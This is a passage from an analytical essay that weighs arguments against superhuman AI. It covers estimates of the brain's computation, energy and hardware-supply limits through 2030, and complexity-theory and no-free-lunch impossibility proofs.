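| Mechanistic | the signals that neurons send each other | 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional, visual cortex | an image classifier, scaled up to the whole brain | 10<sup>13</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Functional, retina | a program that detects edges and motion, scaled up | 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Functional, retina | neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells, scaled up | 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> |
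| Limit | 20 watts and the Landauer limit | a ceiling of 10<sup>19</sup> to 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, depending on erasures per operation |
| Communication | traffic between neurons compared with traffic inside computers | about 10<sup>14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each receives a pulse about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> pulses cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per pulse, this gives the range in the table. Carlsmith then checks whether other processes would raise the estimate. Standard models use 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron to compute when it fires, which gives the same range for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Many models of learning add only a few operations per pulse. Hormone-like signals and non-neuronal cells matter to the brain,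 but most act slowly or over wide areas, so they probably add little computation.

Much of the gap between Carlsmith's and Dettmers's estimates comes from how often they assume synapses update. Dettmers recomputed every synapse 200 times a second, whereas Carlsmith counted computation at a synapse only when a pulse arrives. Carlsmith acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice. If every synapse updated every millisecond, Carlsmith's estimate would start at 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

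The functional estimates involve more guesswork. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith started with a classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s to label ten images a second. For the middle estimate, he assumed that matching human vision would take 100 times as much and that labeling images uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he calls both assumptions "very made-up."

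One piece of evidence supports a figure as high as Dettmers's. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron. By Carlsmith's calculation, their network needs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, which would mean 10<sup>21</sup> for a whole brain. Carlsmith gives this result limited weight because such networks may be far larger than they need to be. Modeling each neuron could also take more computation than necessary, since in some recordings the activity of thousands of neighboring neurons varies in only about ten independent ways.

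Carlsmith concludes that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is required. These are one person's judgments and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, but later work has mostly stayed close to them:

- *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s directly from Carlsmith.
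- *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10<sup>16</sup>, with a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, and warns that the question has no canonical answer.
- *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, starts from Carlsmith's figure and raises it to about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> on the grounds that brains are efficient. It allows a factor of 100 either way.
- *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) arrives at 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup>. It budgets for neurons firing at their maximum rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, far above their average rate.

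The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four took their figure from Carlsmith. It is also still unclear which biological details a faithful copy of a brain would need, a question that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes as central and unresolved.

### The energy argument of Stiefel and Coggan

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reach a much more dramatic conclusion. They argue that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would need far more power than any industrial nation can generate. They write the requirement as a product of four terms:

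E<sub>ASI</sub> = E<sub>brain</sub> × *f* × *G* × *s*

E<sub>brain</sub> is the power of a human brain, estimated at 12 watts. *f* is how many times as much energy a computer needs as a brain to do the same work. *G* is the number of people the machine must outdo, and *s* is the margin by which it must outdo them.

Stiefel and Coggan base *f* on the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. One of its simulations covered 10 million neurons and drew 270 kilowatts. Scaling up by the number of neurons, they estimate 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. The simulation also took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity, so they multiply by 30,000 to match the speed of a living brain and arrive at an *f* of 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>. For *G* they use the world population of 8 billion, and for *s* they use 3, because a human brain is about three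 times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output. For a machine that has to outdo only one person, it is still 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Stiefel and Coggan divide 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts and get 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>, but the correct ratio is 2.3 × 10<sup>8</sup>, so all their totals are four times too high. Correcting this still leaves the single-person case at about 200 times American capacity, and their premises matter much more than this error.

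One premise, that the machine must do the work of a whole population, sets the requirement too high. It rests on the fact that human achievements are collective, but superhuman AI has to beat the best individual experts, and no expert has the combined brainpower of 8 billion people. Even under Genewein and colleagues' much stricter definition of superintelligence, which involves tens of thousands of experts, the total would be at least 80,000 times smaller. Adding up brains also counts the same knowledge many times. Millions of people separately learn to read, whereas a developer can train one model and copy it.

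The other premise is that the machine must do as much computation as a detailed simulation of neurons. Stiefel and Coggan agree that it need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist on "the same amount of computation" and rule out shortcuts through clever programming. They accept that leaving out biological detail might reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000, but say this would only reduce the problem. In the single-person case it would nearly solve it, because a thousandth of 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts is less than American generating capacity, and correcting the slip brings it down to about a fifth of that capacity.

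Better chips also reduce the figure. The Blue Brain simulation performed about 5 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per joule, while NVIDIA rates its 2026 Rubin data centers at 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> in 8-bit arithmetic. Detailed simulations need more than 8-bit precision and rarely reach peak speed, so the real gain would be well below the apparent factor of 1,300, though still large. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to current computer architectures and say that superintelligence is possible in principle.

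### An upper bound where the argument needs a lower one

Both arguments estimate the computation needed to imitate a brain and depend on the assumption that human-level intelligence needs at least that much.

The computation needed to simulate a brain is only an upper bound on what human-level intelligence needs. Dettmers argues that simulating a brain takes at least 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Even if that is right, human-level intelligence could need 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s or 10<sup>12</sup>. Treating the brain estimate as the requirement for human-level intelligence therefore needs a separate argument that the two are close.

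Carlsmith compares the problem to that of a town that wants to know whether it has enough bricks to build a bridge, when the only existing bridge used 100,000. The town knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it can't tell from one bridge how few would do. Carlsmith acknowledges that his own figures have the same limitation. They are estimates of how much computation would be enough, and the minimum could be lower than all of them.

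Stiefel and Coggan defend the step with an analogy. An ox and a car work very differently, they point out, but pulling a cart a given distance takes the same energy with either. This is a poor guide to computation. The cart's weight and the road's friction fix the work of pulling it, but the number of operations used to solve a problem depends on the method. Sorting a million names by comparing every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a standard sorting method produces the same list with about 20 million. Some problems have proven minimums, but nobody has proved one for human-level intelligence anywhere near 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

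### Whether evolution has already found the best method

The best argument for thinking that *R* is close to *B*, which Dettmers makes at some length, is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make brains efficient. Brains use a lot of energy, and each species seems to have about as many neurons as its diet can support. Humans could support such large brains only after they learned to cook. An organ that uses this much energy should be under intense selection pressure to avoid waste. Brains also contain hundreds of types of neuron, and many of their circuits have survived almost unchanged in species that diverged long ago, which would be surprising if much better designs were easy to find. Dettmers considers it naive to expect engineers to do better when they don't yet understand how the brain learns.

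Independent evidence suggests that evolution can produce very efficient machinery. Carlsmith cites a finding by Kempes and colleagues that cells build proteins using only about ten times the minimum energy the Landauer limit sets for the information they process.

Evolution favored brains that use little energy, not ones that minimize floating-point operations (FLOP). A neuron can add up thousands of signals with little energy because electric charge adds up by itself, while a digital computer has to carry out each addition. Simulating a brain therefore takes a lot of computation, but that doesn't mean the brain's method is the best one for a computer. A chip has strengths that the brain lacks, including exact arithmetic and signals that travel far faster than nerve impulses.

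Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers don't share. Carlsmith lists limits on the brain's volume, energy use, growth and genome, along with slow and unreliable parts and the need to modify working brains rather than start again with a new design. Evolution also selected for survival and reproduction, which depended little on skill at proving theorems or writing software. If the brain is close to the best possible design for anything, that is more likely to be seeing, moving and dealing with other people.

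Dettmers acknowledges some truth in a related objection, that airplanes fly well without copying the details of birds, and replies that the real question is how much detail can be left out. That is a fair question, but it doesn't establish how much computation is needed. Dettmers also complains that nobody can refute the claim that better algorithms than the brain's will appear, since the only test is to build them. However, someone who argues from limits is making a claim about every possible algorithm and has to support it. People have also already built such algorithms for particular tasks. Stiefel and Coggan agree that computers became superhuman at chess long ago, and chess programs did so with far less computation than simulating a brain would take. Stiefel and Coggan set such cases aside because the domains are narrow, which was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

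The evolutionary argument is more convincing for learning than for thinking. People still learn many things from far fewer examples than AI models need, so the brain's learning method may well be better than any that engineers have found. This is a reason to expect training to keep requiring a lot of computation for some time, but it doesn't show that a trained system must use as much computation as a simulated brain.

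### The estimates against the computers of 2026

Measured against NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin data center, at its 8-bit peak of 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, the estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Power needed | Systems per data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10<sup>15</sup> | 140 watts | 700,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the mechanistic range | 10<sup>17</sup> | 14 kilowatts | 7,000 |
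| Dettmers | 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 150 megawatts | 0.7 |
| Stiefel and Coggan, one brain simulated in real time | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 60 gigawatts | 0.002 |

These are best cases, because programs seldom reach peak speed and a system also needs enough memory and fast enough connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and connections, rather than arithmetic, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains. Still, a single Rubin processor peaks at about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s, 17 times Carlsmith's central figure.

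The AI models of 2026 clearly use much less computation than Dettmers's estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Developers rarely publish the details, but a language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one) it writes. If a model has a trillion active parameters, writing 100 tokens a second takes about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, about five million times less than Dettmers's estimate. The assumed parameter count could be wrong by a factor of 100 without changing the conclusion, because a 100-megawatt data center could not run even one copy of a model that needed 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, and companies serve many users at once.

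These models have written proofs for famous mathematical problems and do some coding jobs in minutes that take people hours. Such tasks need far less computation than the estimates for simulating a brain. The models still fail at much of what people can do, so we can't infer from them how much computation human-level intelligence as a whole needs. Anyone who argues that the remaining abilities need 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s would have to explain why they need millions of times more computation than mathematics does.

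Parts of Dettmers's 2015 forecast can now be checked. Dettmers expected slow connections between processors to hold back deep learning, so much that adding computers could slow training. *GATE* gives about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as the training computation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Even if the training had taken a full year, the hardware must have averaged 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s on a real deep-learning task. That is about 550 times the practical speed Dettmers gave for Tianhe-2, or nine doublings in less than eight years. This growth is slightly ahead of the fastest of Dettmers's three schedules, which led to 2037, and far ahead of the three-year doubling Dettmers favored.

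This comparison is weakened by the fact that AI training uses less precise arithmetic than the forecast's scientific benchmark, and much of the gain came from that change and from higher spending. But Dettmers wanted to know how much useful computation deep learning would get, and deep learning turned out to work well enough with less precise arithmetic. By the loosest measure, peak 8-bit speed, two Rubin data centers would already exceed 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, eleven years before the earliest of the three dates.

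Dettmers was also too pessimistic about some abilities. For example, Dettmers wrote in the post that deep learning would not be able "for quite some time" to judge from a plant's appearance how much water and sunshine it needs. Ordinary chatbots can now answer such questions from a photograph. The main prediction, that there will be no singularity this century, can't be graded yet. Dettmers returned to the subject in 2025 with an argument that relies more on hardware limits.

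The estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is not strong evidence that human-level AI is impossible. A system running at that rate for 30 years would perform about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of what conventional chips at their estimated limit could perform in a year with 1% of the world's energy. The estimate is a better argument about cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and Rubin's peak efficiency, the system would use about $12,000 of electricity an hour, so it could be superhuman without meeting the $25-an-hour standard for transformative AGI. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s were enough, the electricity would cost about a cent an hour.

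A forecaster who accepts Carlsmith's judgment should give at least a 90% chance that 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level system. Once one or two data centers of this size are available for the purpose, doubt about whether they can do enough arithmetic to match a brain should lower the forecaster's probability of human-level AI by about a tenth at most. A much lower probability has to be based on another obstacle, such as the cost of training, a shortage of chips and power, or the difficulty of finding the right software.

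## Whether chips, electricity and money will run short

One or two large data centers can probably do enough arithmetic to run a human-level system, but training better systems takes more and more computation. The amount used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year in 2024, and nothing that depends on factories and power stations can grow that fast for long. Skeptics can therefore argue, without appealing to the laws of physics, that chips, electricity or money will run short within a few years, before anyone reaches superhuman AI.

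Dettmers gave the strongest recent version of this argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). Dettmers knows the hardware well, having spent years finding ways to run AI models with less memory.

### The case that hardware has stopped improving

Dettmers starts from the observation that shrinking transistors makes arithmetic much more efficient but helps far less with moving data. Designers keep frequently used numbers close to the arithmetic circuits, in small memories called caches. A bigger cache holds more but responds more slowly because its contents lie farther away. Past some point, extra arithmetic circuits sit idle because memory can't supply data fast enough.

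Dettmers concludes from this that the performance per cost of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) peaked around 2018. Later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as arithmetic on 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, but 4-bit numbers leave little room for further halving.

*The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026) examines a generation of AI chips marketed as a 30-fold improvement. It finds that the gain falls to about 18-fold once a one-time accounting change is removed, and that the underlying hardware improved by only 47%.

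Taken literally, though, the claim about 2018 is wrong. The V100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip that year, cost about $10,000. The H100 of 2022 cost about $30,000 and performed roughly eight times as many 16-bit operations a second, so 16-bit arithmetic per dollar rose about 2.6-fold, even without switching to shorter number formats. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, rose only about 3.7-fold, or about a quarter per dollar in four or five years, so Dettmers's claim is much closer to the truth for moving data than for arithmetic.

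The argument also relies on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and training computation. They imply that each further step of improvement multiplies the computation needed. If one step takes ten times as much, three steps take a thousand times as much. While computation per dollar was doubling every two years, a developer could wait just under seven years and buy the next step for the same money. If computation per dollar stops growing, the next step costs ten times as much however long the developer waits. Dettmers therefore expected scaling to last one more year, or perhaps two, before further improvement became physically infeasible.

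A halt within two years doesn't follow from Dettmers's hardware claim alone, because spending would also have to stop growing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per dollar 1.5-fold. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at that rate, a tenfold increase in computation would take 2.5 years instead of 1.7.

### Fu's reply

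Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels (low-level programs that run on AI chips) at the cloud company Together AI, replied the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that hardware constraints are real but thinks today's systems are far from their limits.

One of Fu's reasons is that developers use their chips inefficiently. Advanced training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often achieve only about 20% of the arithmetic the chips could do in theory. When finished models answer users, the figure is often below 10%.

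This low utilization is partly the problem that Dettmers describes. A language model performs only about two operations with each parameter it reads from memory, but in the time an H100 takes to read one 16-bit parameter, it could perform almost 600. A chip serving a single user would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators raise utilization by processing many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, and better software can probably raise it further. But this gain is also limited, because raising utilization in training from 20% to 60% would only triple the useful computation, which is less than a year of growth at the fourfold rate.

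Fu's other reason is that models lag behind hardware. The models of late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and developers had barely begun to train on clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones. Even if chips had stopped improving then, models would have kept benefiting for some time from chips already bought. This seems the better of the two replies, since a lag of a year or two could outlast Dettmers's short deadline.

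The two researchers discussed their essays in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), and agreed on more than the essays' titles suggest. Both thought that AI's impact would come from useful systems that people adopt, and both were enthusiastic about agents. Fu said that agents could already help write GPU kernels, which he regarded as some of the hardest programming there is, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind.

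Dettmers and Fu disagree partly about what "AGI" means. Dettmers's definition includes physical work, so under it slow progress in robotics is itself a reason to say that AGI will not happen. Fu mainly defends the prospect of AI that is useful across many kinds of work. Neither is the same as superhuman AI, which would not require a body but would require much more than usefulness.

### Supply in late 2026

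Developers seldom publish the training computation of their newest models, so chip sales, data centers and spending are better guides to supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* collects recent estimates:

| Measure | Growth |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data center | doubling every 7 months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year |
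| World capacity for running AI agents | 4.6-fold in a year |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | fourfold a year |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | threefold a year |

Chip output has grown steadily since a surge in 2023. Broadcom, which supplies the TPU chips that Google designed, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s because customers moved to more powerful chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the same quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

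In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that people's use of tokens was rising much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

Electricity is scarce in particular places rather than in total. Physics World reports a forecast that data centers of all kinds will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of roughly 100 gigawatts and a few percent of the world's electricity. The hard part is delivering several gigawatts to one site within a year or two. In 2025 Epoch AI and EPRI, a power-industry research institute, estimated that all AI data centers in the United States had a combined capacity of about 5 gigawatts. They also estimated that training, experiments and running finished models each used about a third of AI's power.

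Money may be the tightest of the three. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) expects total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. The piece also discusses whether the borrowing would raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI. Spread over four or five years, $10 trillion is about 2% of world output a year. Spending that much is conceivable, but sustaining the recent growth rate soon wouldn't be. If annual spending reached 2% of world output and kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 30% three years later.

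### How long the growth can continue

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether fourfold yearly growth in training computation could last until the end of the decade. That is an extraordinary rate. Mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest, in the 1980s, and the sequencing of human genomes grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015. Epoch AI considered four possible constraints:

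- **Power.** A run at a single site in 2030 could probably draw 1 to 5 gigawatts, and a run spread over several sites 2 to 45.
- **Chips.** Manufacturers have limited capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and for the high-bandwidth memory itself.
- **Data.** Larger models need more text and other material to learn from.
- **Latency.** Training proceeds in steps, and each has to finish before the next begins. Signals take time to cross the cluster at every step, so a run of fixed length can include only so many.

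*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* identified power and chips as the biggest obstacles, as The Decoder reported, but concluded that training runs of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Epoch AI also identified power as the first constraint in later work. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, and it expected companies to find the chips and money more easily than the power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Nine gigawatts is well above the 1 to 5 considered feasible for one site in the earlier analysis. The power needed for frontier training had been more than doubling each year, and at that rate a single site would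 run short about a year before June 2030. Developers could then split the run between sites, though this would make it more complex. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, roughly one to three times the combined capacity of all American AI data centers in 2025.

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that existing trends in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy could all continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible causes of a slowdown. It didn't single out one constraint that would take effect first.

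*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic and predicts that money will run short first. Once companies can no longer multiply their budgets, training computation would grow only as fast as computation per dollar, which is three or four times slower on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown would begin between 2027 and 2029, and progress that would have taken six years would take 20 to 25 years.

A shortage of training data could then make things worse. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token but need more training text. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a model that uses one parameter in eight needs about three times as many training tokens per active parameter as a model that uses them all, and one that uses one in 32 needs about six times as many.

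These analyses disagree less than they seem to, since they all allow for a few years of rapid growth and then a sharp slowdown around 2030. They differ mainly on whether AI will earn enough by then to pay for another round of growth, which can't be settled by measuring chips or power lines.

### Dettmers's prediction one year on

The shorter of Dettmers's two deadlines falls this month, December 2026, and growth in computing supply shows no sign of stopping. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 2.5-fold during the year, and the largest data center kept growing faster than that. For his prediction to come true by the longer deadline, December 2027, supply would have to stop growing within a year, while companies are still building larger sites.

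Dettmers's claim that GPUs would no longer improve meaningfully has held up a little better. Anderson's figure of 47% is a modest gain for a whole generation. But Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on reading from memory, so the difference suggests that newer hardware, or the software on it, became much better at moving data. Dettmers had expected progress in moving data to stall, while Fu had expected room for improvement.

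AI's abilities also rose quickly over the year, as the jump on the Remote Labor Index shows. Better software can produce such gains without larger training runs, so they are weaker evidence against Dettmers than they seem. But they do count against the inference that AI will stagnate if hardware does.

Dettmers's own laboratory has supplied more evidence of the same kind. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, reported good output from a model stored at 1.5 bits per parameter, which takes about a tenth of the memory of the usual 16 bits. Such methods let a 125-billion-parameter model run on an ordinary desktop computer's graphics card. Dettmers also wrote that agents had cut research projects from a year to weeks or even days, and rejected the idea that the future of research belongs to whoever has the most GPUs. These statements are consistent with doubting the value of scale, but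 hard to reconcile with the expectation that AI would soon stop improving for lack of hardware.

The essay's title can't be graded, since it gives no date.

### What a shortage would change

A shortage of chips or power raises their price, and the buyers who value them most get them first. The leading AI developers are well placed to be those buyers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They could therefore have more than tripled their computation by outbidding everyone else for existing chips. Patel therefore expects OpenAI and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable AI computing within a few years.

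High prices also fund new supply, though slowly, because factories and power stations take years to build. In the meantime, a developer can run a training job for longer, spread it over several sites or find a cheaper method. These options affect when a system arrives or how much it costs. Shortages would make superhuman AI impossible only if supply stayed below what it requires permanently, and a queue for transformers or memory chips is not evidence that it will.

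How long the delay lasts depends on which sources of growth stop. The table uses Genewein and colleagues' rates, with software improving threefold a year, to estimate roughly how long a thousandfold rise in effective compute would take in each case. The thousandfold figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how large a rise superhuman AI needs.

| What keeps growing | Growth per year | Years to a thousandfold rise |
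|---|---|---|
| Spending, computation per dollar and software | 11-fold | 2.9 |
| Spending and software | 7.5-fold | 3.4 |
| Computation per dollar and software | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| Software only | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Computation per dollar only | 1.5-fold | 17 |
| Computation per dollar only, at a slower pace | 1.2-fold | 38 |

If Dettmers is right about chips and nothing else changes, the delay is about six months. If investors stop increasing their spending, it is less than two years. The delay becomes very long only when spending stops growing and software stops improving, and it is longest when chips also improve slowly. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a freeze in spending would probably slow software too, and the true delay could be several times the table's figure.

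A forecaster can therefore use the supply premise to lower the probability of superhuman AI in the early 2030s, but most of the reduction must come from a judgment about investors. According to the most detailed analyses, companies will probably manage the limits on power and chips until 2030. The premise lowers the probability for later dates much less. Even if spending stopped growing and software stopped improving in 2030, growth in computation per dollar at the 1.5-fold rate would still bring the thousandfold rise by 2047.

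## Proofs that superhuman AI is impossible or intractable

A shortage of chips, power or money can delay superhuman AI but can't make it impossible. A theorem could rule it out permanently, because it would hold regardless of date or budget, and several researchers and philosophers believe they have one. Each argument starts from a result in logic, statistics or computer science and adds a bridging premise connecting it to intelligence. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, so the arguments depend on their bridging premises.

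The premises of these proofs tend to fail in the same few ways. Some proofs rely on theorems about the worst case, though an AI mostly faces typical cases. Others rely on theorems about exact answers when approximate ones would be good enough. Some arguments, if sound, would also show that human brains can't do what they already do.

### Hard problems and good answers

Suppose a salesman has to visit *n* cities and return home by the shortest route. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes. With 10 cities that is 181,440, which a computer can check in an instant. With 30 cities it is about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about 140 trillion years.

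Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup>. The class NP contains problems whose solutions are easy to check. An *NP-hard* problem, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

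Yet people have found the exact shortest tour of 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest.

A simple method shows how to know this without knowing the shortest tour. Suppose the shortest road network linking all the cities is 100 kilometers long. No tour can be shorter than that, because a tour with one leg removed still links all the cities. A driver who follows every road in the network out and back covers 200 kilometers, and skipping cities already visited can only shorten the trip. This quick method therefore always gives a tour at most twice as long as the shortest one. More elaborate methods narrow the gap to a small fraction of a percent.

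Both records appear in an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which replies to people who think that hard problems put a cap on intelligence. Gwern reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Such tasks can be solved only when they are small.
3. Even the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
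4. Slightly larger solutions bring only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small effects in the long run.

On this view, even very capable AI would change little. Gwern considers all these premises questionable or false. Hardness proofs usually assume that the solver needs an exact answer in every case, including the worst. Logistics companies use good routes without needing the best ones, and engineers routinely check software with programs that solve typical cases of NP-hard problems. People can also change the problem, as when someone puts barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot that navigates badly by sight can do well.

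Gwern's appeal to faster hardware and better-written code is less convincing. If each city added to a travelling salesman problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities. On problems that do grow this way, an AI's advantage would have to come from better shortcuts rather than speed.

But humans face the same hard problems, and superhuman AI only has to handle them better. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that machines would need only "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. Chess and Go are also intractable when generalized to boards of any size, yet machines surpassed people at both.

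A well-known version of the argument, from the technologist Ramez Naam, begins with an AI that is already superhuman. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2 is about 70% of 2). This is a reason to doubt explosive self-improvement, but it doesn't rule out superhuman AI.

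The same gap between worst and typical cases appears in the training of neural networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes Blum and Rivest's theorem that it is NP-complete to decide whether any setting of the weights lets a network with just two hidden units and one output classify a given set of examples correctly. Developers can still train networks with billions of weights because they don't need a perfect fit and their data are not the contrived examples that make the problem hard.

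Some problems are hard even in typical cases, and cryptographers depend on them. If the usual assumptions are right, neither a human expert nor an AI of any intelligence can break a well-designed cipher by analyzing it.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that, averaged over all possible rules, no learning method beats any other on cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a learner has to predict a rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight possible strings of three bits. There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 such rules. After the learner has seen seven answers, two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules were equally likely to begin with, every method of guessing the last answer is right half the time.

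This would limit AI only if the world's rules were a random draw from all possible rules. They clearly aren't, because almost all possible rules for long strings look like noise, and the world's rules don't. If the rules were random, people couldn't learn anything either.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, adds that a good model exists for any particular computable function, even though no model is best for all of them. The networks that first became good at recognizing photographs had a structure suited to natural images. Computer scientists call such a built-in assumption an *inductive bias*. The theorems show that every learner needs one, so no machine could learn well in every conceivable world, but superhuman AI only has to work in the actual world.

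### Learning human behavior from examples

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) present the most ambitious of the recent proofs in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim to prove that creating human-level AI by machine learning is intractable, and that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy." They don't claim that human-level AI is impossible in principle, because they accept that human thinking is a form of computation.

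They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of what people do in different situations and looks for a program that behaves similarly. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and define it with these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *D* | the distribution from which Ingenia draws pairs of a situation *s* and a behavior *b* |
| *n* | the number of bits needed to describe a situation |
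| *B* | all possible behaviors |
| *B*<sub>*s*</sub> | the behaviors that would be human-like in situation *s* |
| *K* | the greatest length allowed for the program |

Ingenia succeeds by finding a program *A*, no longer than *K*, for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| is the chance that a behavior picked at random would be human-like, and ε(*n*) is the required improvement on chance. This improvement can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. For example, if ε(*n*) is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup> and situations are 1,000 bits long, the required improvement is one in a million. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time, as long as its probability of success meets the same condition.

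Van Rooij and colleagues make the task easier in other ways too. The data contain no errors, Ingenia can draw as many examples as time allows, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented. They reason that if the problem is intractable even under these conditions, the real problem must be at least as hard.

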